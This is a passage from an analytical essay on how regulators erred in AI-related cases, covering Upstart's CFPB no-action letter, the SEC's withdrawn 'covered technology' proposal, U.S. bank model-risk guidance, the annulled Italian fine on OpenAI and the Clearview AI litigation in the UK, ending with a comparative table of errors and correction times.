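A regulator can also be too accommodating towards a new method. Upstart, an American online lender, uses AI and unconventional data, such as an applicant's education, to decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. A lender that never looks at race can still break the law if it relies on something closely linked to race. In 2017 it was unclear how this applied to a model with many unusual variables.

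Upstart asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) for a *no-action letter*, in which an agency promises not to act against a company over a described activity. It was the first company to get one under the bureau's policy, according to JD Supra's *Fintech Legal Report* (2022). The letter lasted three years and required Upstart to report lending and compliance data regularly. PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network* notes that the bureau would also learn from these reports how alternative data affects lending decisions.

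In August 2019 the bureau published results that Upstart had supplied. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a model that used only traditional credit data, and its average interest rates were 16% lower (a 20% average would fall to 16.8%). The bureau reported no differences for minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis under the agreed plan.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested loan offers for invented borrowers who were identical except for the university they had attended. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University.

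The two findings are compatible because a model can approve more people of every race than a traditional model does and still charge graduates of some universities more than equally creditworthy graduates of others. The bureau's comparison might not reveal this, because it measured averages over large groups. The advocates' test isolated one variable but could not show how Black applicants fared overall. Legality would also depend on whether Upstart had a business justification for using the variable and whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, and neither test settled those points.

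On 30 November 2020 the bureau granted Upstart a second no-action letter for another 36 months. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) reports that the bureau agreed not to make supervisory findings or bring an enforcement action against Upstart for discrimination under the credit law, or to use its power over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In return, Upstart had to notify the bureau before making any significant change to the model.

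### Why the arrangement ended

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables. The CFPB said it needed enough time to evaluate them rigorously. Upstart then asked to give up its no-action letter, and the CFPB ended it on 8 June. According to the order, Upstart wanted to make "time-sensitive model changes" that a proper review would not leave time for, Banking Dive reported. The company said it needed to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change, according to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company’s request to end no action letter* (2022).

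Both sides had reasonable concerns. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and its model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default, but the economy has worsened and the true figure is 8%. For each month that a review delays a new model, the lender makes loans that will lead to 30 more defaults than it priced in, or 90 over three months. But a new variable may act as a substitute for race, and if the bureau doesn't check before the change, it may find out only after thousands of people have received worse offers.

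The letter failed because the bureau was approving a fixed version of a changing model. The bureau promised three years of protection based on Upstart's tests of the model as it stood at the time. It had foreseen the problem and required Upstart to give notice of changes, but its review took longer than the company was willing to wait. The FDA's change control plans for medical software avoid some of this delay because the agency approves in advance how an update will be tested.

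Upstart itself asked to leave, and the bureau did not say in 2022 that it had been wrong to issue the letter, so ending it was not a correction. The bureau's policy was changing at the same time. In May 2022, under a director who had taken office the previous October, it had announced that it would make less use of no-action letters, which it said had "proved to be ineffective". This criticism of the whole programme does not show that Upstart's letter was unlawful or based on false facts. The letters are best classed as disputed decisions. The strongest complaint concerns the renewal, because the advocates had published their test nine months earlier and the bureau could have asked Upstart to explain the gap.

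The letter had given the bureau advance notice of changes to Upstart's model, which it does not normally get from a lender, although critics saw the arrangement as a favour to the company. When the letter ended, Upstart lost its protection and became subject to the ordinary law, but the bureau lost that notice because Upstart could now change the model without asking.

### A definition that covered spreadsheets

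The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers and investment advisers, went wrong in a third way, though the risk it had noticed was real. A trading app earns more when its customers trade more, and a program that analyses their behaviour might learn that a message at nine in the morning makes them buy. If the program is designed to increase trading, it may benefit the firm and harm its customers even if nobody told it to put the firm's interests first.

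In July 2023, under its chair Gary Gensler, the SEC proposed rules on what it called *covered technology*. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any conflict of interest connected with using such technology in dealings with investors. Dorsey's *SEC Proposes Rules* explains that they would also have needed written policies and records. Disclosing a conflict would not have been enough, which a lawyer quoted in PLANADVISER's *SEC Proposal Would Require Elimination of Conflicts When Using AI* called fairly unusual.

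The difficulty was the breadth of the definition. It covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function", as well as any algorithm, model, correlation matrix or similar method, as long as it "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment-related behaviour or outcomes. The law firm Willkie gave the example of a private equity adviser using an Excel spreadsheet for financial modelling, and expected the rules to affect nearly every broker and adviser in some way.

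An adviser might show a client a spreadsheet that projects retirement savings at 5% a year. The spreadsheet forecasts an investment outcome, so it is covered technology, and showing it to the client is probably an interaction with an investor. If the adviser also earns a fee that grows with the client's savings, there is arguably a conflict, and the adviser would have to examine it and perhaps remove its effect. The same duties would apply to an app that sends personalised messages to two million people. The SEC defined the technology too broadly, so the cost of the rule would fall on many firms that do not create the risk.

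One argument for a broad definition was that a narrow one, such as "machine learning", dates quickly and is easy to avoid by using a different kind of software. Covering only tools that use the firm's revenue as an input or a goal would also have left a gap. A program without access to revenue figures can still learn to encourage frequent trading, because trading frequency and revenue rise together. The risk comes from a tool's effect on customers, which is harder to write into a definition than a list of techniques. A better rule might have started from tools that adjust what each customer sees according to that customer's past behaviour, which would have included the app and left out the spreadsheet.

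### Objections and withdrawal

Many commenters asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal. The trade association IPA agreed that some uses of the technology raised legitimate concerns but urged the agency to start again with a more targeted rule. Hester Peirce, one of the five commissioners, had objected from the start that the agency was in effect "banning technologies we don't like".

The best evidence of a mistake comes from officials behind the proposal. William Birdthistle, who had led the SEC division responsible for investment advisers and helped draft the rules, told a congressional hearing in September 2023 that he too was concerned about the breadth of the definition. The following March he said it would probably have to change, though he did not expect the project to go away. PLANADVISER's *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* reports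 both statements. In May 2024 Gensler confirmed that he had asked staff to consider a modified version, and in July the SEC's agenda listed a second proposal targeted for October, according to PLANADVISER.

The SEC did not publish a second proposal before the change of government. On 12 June 2025 it withdrew this proposal and thirteen others, all from the previous administration, according to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act. It does not say that the definition, or anything else, was wrong.

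The withdrawal was a policy change. Under new leadership, the SEC dropped fourteen proposals on different subjects in one notice, and it would probably have dropped this one even if it had been well drafted. But the definition was flawed on the facts available in July 2023, since anyone could have tested it against a spreadsheet. The old leadership was already planning to revise the definition, which suggests that it would have changed even without an election.

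The evidence falls just short of an admission of error by the agency. Birdthistle's remarks were personal, and the official agenda promised a new proposal without conceding a fault in the old one. The definition is best classed as a disputed decision in which the critics have much the stronger case. It did little direct harm, because commenters identified the problem before any firm had to comply, as they did when the health department tried to exempt medical software in 2021. But the public lost the narrower rule. The proposal was withdrawn after nearly two years, leaving no specific rule to address the concern about apps that learn to encourage trading.

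### New guidance on bank models

American bank supervisors already had instructions for judging computer models in general. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a bank loses money or breaks the law by relying on a faulty model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

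On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance still discusses how to test and monitor models, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

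The agencies avoided the SEC's mistake. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and they expressly exclude simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. They also exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. They explained that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

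The agencies' decision to wait is hard to call an error, because the copyright and patent offices had shown how quickly an early rule can lose its factual basis. But the agencies excluded the models that banks had least experience of judging. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to sort out most of the problems themselves. The agencies said they would soon ask banks and others for information about the use of AI.

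Other officials tried to fill the gap. In September the umbrella group for state bank regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month a group of attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system and asked it to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

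On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, covering mainly generative and agentic AI. Its title refers to "super intelligence", the term the government had adopted by executive order that autumn to replace "artificial intelligence". Despite the title, the framework deals with ordinary banking work such as loan decisions, payments and customer service.

In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners that they may rank a system by the harm its failure could cause and by how much it does without human oversight, with less weight on its technical sophistication. A simple program with authority to start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents. An examiner who followed this approach with a bank like bunq would first ask what happens when its method misses a criminal and whether the bank would notice, rather than whether the method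 used questions or data analysis.

The framework also covers models that change. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it suggests that a bank could assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and could adapt its checks to how quickly the model changes and whether a supplier updates it continuously. Because the bank does the checking, it avoids the wait for an official that Upstart would have faced. The weakness is that the supervisor sees the bank's own assessment of its model, perhaps only after the model is in use.

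The framework advises examiners and, as Morrison Foerster stresses, creates no new requirements for banks. Supervisors have also made it harder for their staff to criticise banks formally. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked supervisors to reverse those policies, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The higher bar gives some protection against the kind of mistake DNB made in 2019, because an examiner can't object to a method just because it is unfamiliar. But an examiner who suspects that a model is unsound also needs evidence of actual or likely harm, which the bank's own records may not contain.

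## Data protection penalties overturned for lack of authority

Bunq disputed what DNB could demand, but not that DNB was the right authority to supervise it. In two prominent AI cases in data protection, the companies argued that the regulator had no authority to decide at all, and each won in court on that ground alone. One of those rulings has since been reversed.

An agency acts *beyond its powers* when it decides a matter that the law has given to another body or to nobody. If a traffic warden tickets a car one street past the town boundary, the ticket is void even if the car was illegally parked. A court that annuls a penalty for this reason has found that the agency made a legal error about who may decide, and it normally does not consider whether the company broke the rules.

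The rules in these cases come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving. Each country has an authority that enforces the GDPR on its own territory. The regulation also covers companies outside Europe that offer services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour, so a Californian company with no European office can face investigations in many countries at once.

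### The one-stop-shop

A company with an establishment in the EU can avoid this. Under the *one-stop-shop* rule, the authority of the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead on its cross-border cases. The lead authority investigates, sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned and tries to reach agreement with them. If they object and the disagreement persists, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of all the authorities, settles it.

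Other authorities can still act alone if a case affects only their own country, if they need to take urgent provisional measures, or if the lead authority decides not to handle the case.

The rule spares companies contradictory orders. It also makes enforcement against many of the largest technology companies depend on Ireland, where Google, Meta and Apple have their European headquarters. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Spain and Italy have formally expressed concern about Ireland's record. The privacy group noyb calculates that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it announced against major companies, though companies are still contesting billions of euros of those fines in court.

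### Italy's emergency order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from press reports. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

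The order covered much more than the bug, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data and had no apparent legal basis for training its models on it. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and that nothing kept out children under 13, although the service was meant for older users.

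OpenAI blocked access from Italy. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. The table shows the main conditions.

| The Garante's condition | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Tell everyone, including people who do not use ChatGPT, how training uses their data | Published a notice about training |
| Let people object to the use of their data, and have errors corrected or the data deleted | Set up a form for objections and deletion, and kept researching how to correct errors |
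| Stop citing a contract with users as the legal basis for training | Cited its legitimate interests instead |
| Ask users' age before they enter | Blocked anyone who gave an age under 13, and asked older minors to confirm a parent's consent |
| Plan a real check of users' age | Hired the company Yoti to check age from a selfie, an identity document or a credit card |
| Run an information campaign on terms agreed with the Garante | Arranged a newspaper interview and notices in two newspapers, without prior agreement |

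On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again. But in May the Garante told OpenAI that it strongly objected to the campaign, which it had not approved, and it later made this one of its charges.

### The €15 million fine

The Garante sent OpenAI its formal charges on 26 January 2024. They concerned the situation as of 30 March 2023, the day of the emergency order, and OpenAI contested them.

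A company has 72 hours to report a data breach to the competent authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI had reported the bug to the Irish authority, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), on 23 March 2023, and said it had assumed in good faith that the DPC would tell the other authorities. OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary the next day, but when it made the report it had no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority. The Garante argued that OpenAI should have notified Italy, where the bug had potentially affected 440 people.

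The charge about training concerned whether OpenAI had identified a legal basis before it started to use personal data, as a company must. OpenAI relied on *legitimate interests*, which allow a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Its first draft assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release, and a later one was undated. OpenAI replied that it had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans started using it as a service. This reply raises a real legal question, because a website does not offer a service in Europe merely by being accessible there.

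The Garante also found that OpenAI's privacy policy covered ChatGPT's users but not the many other people whose data had been used for training. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and other publications since 2016. These are a poor substitute for a notice, since people who have never used ChatGPT have no reason to look for them.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Gülen (2024), in *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI said the decision undermined Italy's ambitions in AI. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) considers the breaches hard to dispute but makes a more substantial criticism, questioning the size of the fine. The fine was not far below a €20 million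 penalty against Clearview AI, which had built its business on collecting images of faces.

OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision.

### Why the court annulled the fine

The judgment, Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), rests on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that Italy no longer had authority over the case. The argument runs as follows:

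1. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its only EU establishment leads on its cross-border cases.
2. The GDPR does not explain what happens if a company sets up its first EU establishment while a case is pending. The Board dealt with this in EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which is not binding but is an authoritative guide.
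3. According to the Board, every pending case then moves to the new lead authority, unless the first authority has already made a final decision.
4. On 15 February 2024 the DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante made its final decision more than eight months later.
5. It makes no difference whether the infringements had ended before the establishment existed.

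The Garante should therefore have sent the whole case to Ireland in February 2024, and had no power to impose the fine.

The parties disagreed mainly over whether it matters that an infringement has ended. The Garante had already sent Ireland the part of the file on ongoing infringements and kept the part on those it regarded as finished. The Board's opinion distinguishes a *continuing* infringement, a single act or omission that lasts, from a *continuous* one, a series of similar acts. A company that leaves a defective privacy notice on its website for a year commits a continuing infringement, while one that sends illegal marketing emails every Monday commits a continuous one. The Garante treated OpenAI's failure to report the bug to Italy as finished once the 72-hour deadline had passed, although one could argue that it lasted until OpenAI made the report.

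The Garante relied on the Board's statement that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also reasoned that if authority depended on the type of infringement, a regulator would have to examine the merits of a case before knowing whether it was entitled to do so. A single case could also be split between two countries, as OpenAI's had been. The date of a final decision is much easier to establish.

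Both sides invoked the maxim *tempus regit actum*, under which the law in force at the time of an act governs it. OpenAI took the relevant act to be the fine, while the Garante took it to be the infringement. The court considered the maxim irrelevant because OpenAI's circumstances had changed but the law had not.

The court also cited two Italian Supreme Court rulings in which the Garante's power depended on the presence of a company or a stable organisation in Italy. This is the weakest part of the judgment. If such a presence were always necessary, the Garante could not have lawfully opened the case in January 2024, yet the court accepted that it had.

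### A case that may belong to nobody

Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the court explained how Italy lost its authority but not how Ireland could have gained any over conduct that ended before the Irish establishment existed. A lead authority's power comes from the establishment. If Ireland has no power over the launch period and every other country has lost its own, no authority in Europe can deal with those infringements.

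They illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If it opened an office in one EU country and had it recognised a month before the first fine, then on the court's reasoning all the pending cases would move to that country. The authority there might be unable to penalise anything that happened earlier.

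The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing supports them because it covers processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU. The court quoted the definition but did not ask how it could apply to ChatGPT's first months, when OpenAI had no such establishment.

One reply is that the Board's opinion says every pending case moves to the new authority, with no exception for finished infringements. The opinion adds that the first authority's earlier acts remain valid and that the new authority can use the first one's evidence. The Board evidently assumed that the new authority could decide any case it received, but it gave no reason for assuming this where the company had no EU establishment at the time. An opinion also cannot create a power that the GDPR does not give. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for every country, and Christakis and Monga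 think an Italian court should refer it there.

The ruling also gives companies a reason to time when they set up in Europe. The Board had foreseen such *forum shopping*, and wrote that an establishment must be real and lasting and that authorities should check. There is little evidence that OpenAI did this. The company incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the emergency order and said it had been planning the subsidiary before the bug occurred. But the DPC's recognition came only 20 days after the Garante sent its charges, so a company that wanted to escape a pending case could try to arrange the same sequence.

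### What the annulment proves

The annulment is weaker evidence of an error than most rulings that an agency lacked the power to act. No provision of the GDPR settled the question, a single judge decided it at first instance, and the court had each side pay its own costs because the issues were new. The Board's ChatGPT task force had written in May 2024 that cases about continuing or continuous infringements should move to the lead authority, which is consistent with the distinction the Garante made.

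But the Garante had some warning, because other authorities that had opened cases against OpenAI sent their files to Ireland after February 2024. The court counted this against the Garante. The fine is best seen as a decision overruled on a point of law that experts still dispute.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had committed the infringements. It left the other nine grounds undecided, including those about the bug, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy, age checks and the size of the fine. By contrast, a Luxembourg court that annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon in the same month largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

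In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland's DPC to take up the charges, since it thinks the annulment only moved the case to another authority. As of early December 2026, the public record showed no Irish inquiry or decision about ChatGPT's launch and no appeal by the Garante to the Supreme Court. The only documented Irish step is a request for information about the bug, which the DPC sent on 13 April 2023 and OpenAI answered two weeks later.

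### Clearview AI and the British regulator

The second case concerned whether the law covered the company's activity. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from public websites. Its software turns each face into a set of numbers, which it stores in a database of tens of billions of images. Its clients are police forces, national security agencies and their contractors. They upload a photograph and receive pictures of similar faces, with information such as where the pictures came from.

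In 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice requiring it to delete the data of people in the UK. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which considered jurisdiction first. In October 2023 the tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction and annulled the fine and the notice.

The tribunal had separated two issues, according to 11KBW (2025), a barristers' chambers whose members appeared in the case. *Territorial scope* concerns whether the law reaches a company abroad, and the tribunal found that it reached Clearview. *Material scope* concerns the kinds of activity the law covers. The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, and the tribunal thought this excluded Clearview's work because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and security bodies and their contractors (DLA Piper,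 *ICO v Clearview*, 2025).

On 6 October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal set that ruling aside. According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control for themselves, and a private company does not qualify for it just because of who its customers are. Clearview had also argued that its work overlapped with its clients' state functions, and that regulating it would breach the respect that states owe one another. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, the tribunal answered that immunity protects servants or agents of a state who exercise its authority, not commercial activities.

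The judges chose a narrower reading of the exclusion than the ICO had proposed. The ICO still won on three of its four grounds, according to its *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

The Upper Tribunal also agreed that the law reached Clearview in the United States, for somewhat different reasons. It held that automatically collecting and sorting people's data so that someone can later profile them can count as monitoring their behaviour, even if no human is watching. It also held that the law covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring by someone else. For example, a detective in Ohio might upload a suspect's photograph and get back a picture of a woman at a wedding in Leeds. Even if only the detective is monitoring anyone, the search depends on Clearview having collected and indexed her picture.

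The fine could therefore be reinstated, but no tribunal has confirmed it. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the penalty was justified. Clearview appealed again, and *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) gives the hearing dates as 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The campaign group Privacy International replied that serving foreign police does not exempt Clearview. No judgment had appeared by early December.

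As the law now stands, the tribunal was wrong to annul the ICO's fine against Clearview, although for two years the ICO appeared to have clearly exceeded its powers. The Court of Appeal could change the position again. More than four years after the fine, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview's database was lawful.

### Too fast or too slow

The authorities have faced two opposite criticisms over ChatGPT. One is that they moved too fast. The Garante restricted a new kind of service ten days after the bug, before European authorities had agreed how the GDPR applied to training an AI model. It fined OpenAI in November 2024, less than two months before the Board published Opinion 28/2024, its first common position on the subject. The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training if a company passes a case-by-case test.

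The later opinion does little to undermine the Garante's finding that OpenAI could not show it had chosen any legal basis before it started. The Garante had itself offered OpenAI legitimate interests as an acceptable basis in April 2023. The annulment also does not affect the emergency order, because the GDPR allows urgent provisional measures and OpenAI's lawsuit concerned only the later decision. The changes OpenAI made in Italy came from that order and its conditions, not from the fine.

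On the court's reasoning, the fine would have survived the objection about authority if the Garante had made a final decision before 15 February 2024. The Garante received OpenAI's first full set of answers in May 2023, waited until October to ask further questions, and sent its charges in January 2024. That was too late to reach a decision before 15 February, because OpenAI had a right to defend itself and replied in March.

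The opposite criticism, that other authorities decided nothing, has more support. Cross-Border Data Forum's account lists investigations in Spain, Poland, France and several German states, nearly all opened in the spring of 2023. The Board set up a task force that April to coordinate them, but a year later the task force had only "preliminary views". None of these authorities has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The account includes a recollection that, shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another authority said its own decision on OpenAI was ready, though that decision never appeared.

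OpenAI's move to Ireland explains why no other authority issued a decision after February 2024, and by the court's reasoning the other authorities were right to stop. It does not explain why none did in the ten months before. The best defence is caution, because the technology was new and several conflicting decisions would have been worse than none. But the task force existed to prevent such conflicts, and some charges, such as a missing privacy notice, did not raise difficult questions about how a model stores data.

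### Enforcement without fines

The Irish authority, the DPC, has obtained results by persuasion. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause a plan to train language models on the public posts of adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. During the pause, which lasted almost a year, the DPC asked the Board for what became Opinion 28/2024. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output.

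In August 2024, the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend the processing permanently, and the case ended in September on that basis. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI.

Most of the DPC's work on AI is less visible. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss products with the authority before they process data. This avoids some of the problems that defeated the Garante. A company that agrees to change its product has no penalty to appeal, and the change can come before anyone's data goes into a model, which matters because one person's data is hard to remove after training.

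The drawback is that these agreements do not settle legal questions. The DPC does not have to set out findings that a court could test, and other companies learn little about where the limits are. Mistakes are also harder to detect, because there is no formal decision to challenge. An authority that works mainly by agreement will have few decisions overruled, whether its judgement is good or bad.

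The DPC's latest results have the same strengths and weaknesses. On 4 December 2026 it announced that several global technology companies had planned to train AI models on private messages, which they could reach through AI agents connected to users' accounts, but had committed not to after talks with the DPC (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools*, 2026). The commitments also protect people who had written to someone with such an agent, probably without knowing about it. But the DPC did not name the companies, so users cannot tell whether their provider is among them.

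## How the errors arose, who found them and how long correction took

When a regulator settles matters privately, as the Irish data protection authority does, outsiders cannot check its decisions. In each of the twelve AI cases below, an agency put a decision or proposal on record and somebody later found fault with it. The table omits cases in which the agency has the better argument, such as the refusal to register Jason Allen's picture. It also omits the British fine on Clearview AI because, as the law now stands, the tribunal made the mistake. Correction times run from the day the agency acted to the day its decision was withdrawn or set aside, or to 5 December 2026 for open cases.

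| Case | Kind of error | Grade of evidence | Who noticed | Who corrected it | Time taken | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, US | Wrongful grant, missing fact | Office conceded the grant was too broad but blamed the application | Office staff, from social media and news | Copyright Office | 159 days | Similar works whose owners kept quiet |
| *Suryast*, India | Wrongful grant, law | Disputed | Trade press, then the office | Nobody, as far as the record shows | None confirmed after 6 years | Apparently the entry itself |
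| *Suryast*, Canada | Wrongful grant, no check | Disputed, in court | A university law clinic | Nobody yet | None after 5 years | The entry and the system behind it |
| DABUS patent, South Africa | Wrongful grant, procedure | Disputed | Patent lawyers and trade press | Nobody | None after 5 years 4 months | The patent |
| ImageChecker, US | Approval on unrepresentative evidence | Contradicted | University researchers | Nobody | 8 years 9 months to the first large study | The approval |
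| Device exemptions, US | Proposed wrongful grants, law and fact | Admitted | FDA staff and commenters | Health department and FDA | 91 days | Nothing affecting AI software |
| Emotional Perception, UK | Wrongful refusal, law | Overruled | The applicant | Supreme Court | 3 years 8 months | Other refusals already final |
| DeepMind, US | Wrongful refusal, law | Overruled | The applicant | Patent Office panel | About 6 months | Nothing known |
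| bunq, Netherlands | Wrongful order, law and evidence | Overruled in part | The bank | Appeals tribunal | 3 years 3 months | Whether bunq's method catches launderers |
| OpenAI fine, Italy | Penalty without authority | Overruled on a point experts dispute | The company | Court of Rome | 16 months | Whether OpenAI broke the rules |
| Inventorship test, US | Rule stretched from another setting | Disputed | Patent Office under new leaders | Patent Office | 21 months | Claims that applicants dropped |
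| "Covered technology", US | Proposed definition too broad | Disputed | Commenters and one commissioner | SEC, by withdrawal | Nearly 2 years | The risk behind the proposal |

Each total is the time someone took to notice the error plus the time others took to correct it. Emotional Perception knew about its refusal at once, so the whole delay came from procedure. The High Court ruled after 17 months, the Court of Appeal 8 months later and the Supreme Court 19 months after that. During the first 25 months, neither side questioned the 2006 test that eventually decided the case.

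bunq's case spent 7 months in DNB's own objection procedure, 12 in the district court and 20 in the tribunal, according to the dates in DNB's *Bestuurlijke boete Wwft bunq B.V* (2025). The central bank did not wait for the courts. In July 2020 it began checking how far bunq had obeyed the instruction, more than two years before the tribunal overruled part of it.

Nearly nine years passed before anyone published a large study of the mammography software's use in ordinary clinics. In South Africa, by contrast, the problem was noticed within a day. Managing IP's *DABUS* (2021) pointed out the morning after the patent's publication that opposition was still possible, but apparently nobody filed one.

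### Four explanations

One explanation for the errors is that agencies depend on what applicants tell them. This fits the *Zarya* case. The Copyright Office would almost certainly have decided differently if the applicant had disclosed everything, because it had already refused two pictures whose applicants named a program as author. The explanation fails for the other three registers, where applicants disclosed the AI. Sahni named RAGHAV as an author in both India and Canada, and Thaler named DABUS as the inventor.

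Spoor & Fisher's *DABUS*, by two lawyers at a South African firm, examines the forms Thaler filed in South Africa. The standard power of attorney states that the applicant acquired the right to apply from the inventor. On Thaler's form that statement was crossed out, and the lawyers found no other proof of title in the file. The registrar may decide what proof is acceptable, but in their view there has to be some. This is a stronger objection to the grant than the argument about whether machines can invent, because a clerk could have raised it without having any opinion on AI.

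Another explanation is *habit*, meaning that officials put something new into an old category because they always have. The test is whether the agency would have treated an older product the same way. The British hearing officer would probably have refused a conventional music recommender too, so the novelty of neural networks did not cause that error. DNB would have accepted a bank that asked its customers the usual questions, but it objected to bunq because bunq did something else. Habit also fits the American inventorship test, which came from a dispute between human co-inventors, and the FDA's decision in 2002 to accept the same sort of evidence as in 1998.

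The explanation that regulators misapplied old ideas is easy to overuse, because almost any mistake about a new technology looks that way afterwards. It does not fit two cases. The SEC invented a new category and made it too broad. The health department dropped the four criteria that the FDA had used for exemptions since 1998, so following past practice would have prevented the error.

Only the exemption notice may have gone wrong because specialists were bypassed, as the health department apparently wrote it without the FDA. Specialists made the other decisions: DNB's supervisors wrote the instruction to bunq, patent judges rejected DeepMind's claims, and a panel of outside experts unanimously endorsed the mammography software in 1998. The FDA skipped that panel for the rival product in 2002, but the panel had already accepted similar evidence and would probably have done so again.

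Finally, the error may lie in a rule that the agency has no power to change. This explains the British refusal almost completely, since hearing officers must follow the Court of Appeal. It only partly explains the Italian fine, because although the GDPR did not say what happens when a company sets up in Europe during a case, the European Data Protection Board had published its answer in 2019. It does not explain bunq's case, because the Dutch statute left the method open and DNB added the restriction itself.

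Each explanation fits a few cases but not others, and none fits the South African and Canadian grants well. No official published a reason for either of those grants or for the Indian registration. The British, Dutch, Italian and American officials who decided against a company had to write down their reasons, which gave the company something specific to challenge. Written reasons do not prevent mistakes, as the mammography approvals show, but they made several of these mistakes much easier to find.

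### Who challenges a decision

The cases fit the expectation that refusals get challenged and grants mostly do not. In all four decisions against a company, the company contested the decision and got at least part of it set aside. Invoke also asked for reconsideration after the Copyright Office refused to register its picture, and won.

Five of the cases are grants. Publicity, a law clinic or academic researchers brought their problems to light, and no injured rival complained about any of them.

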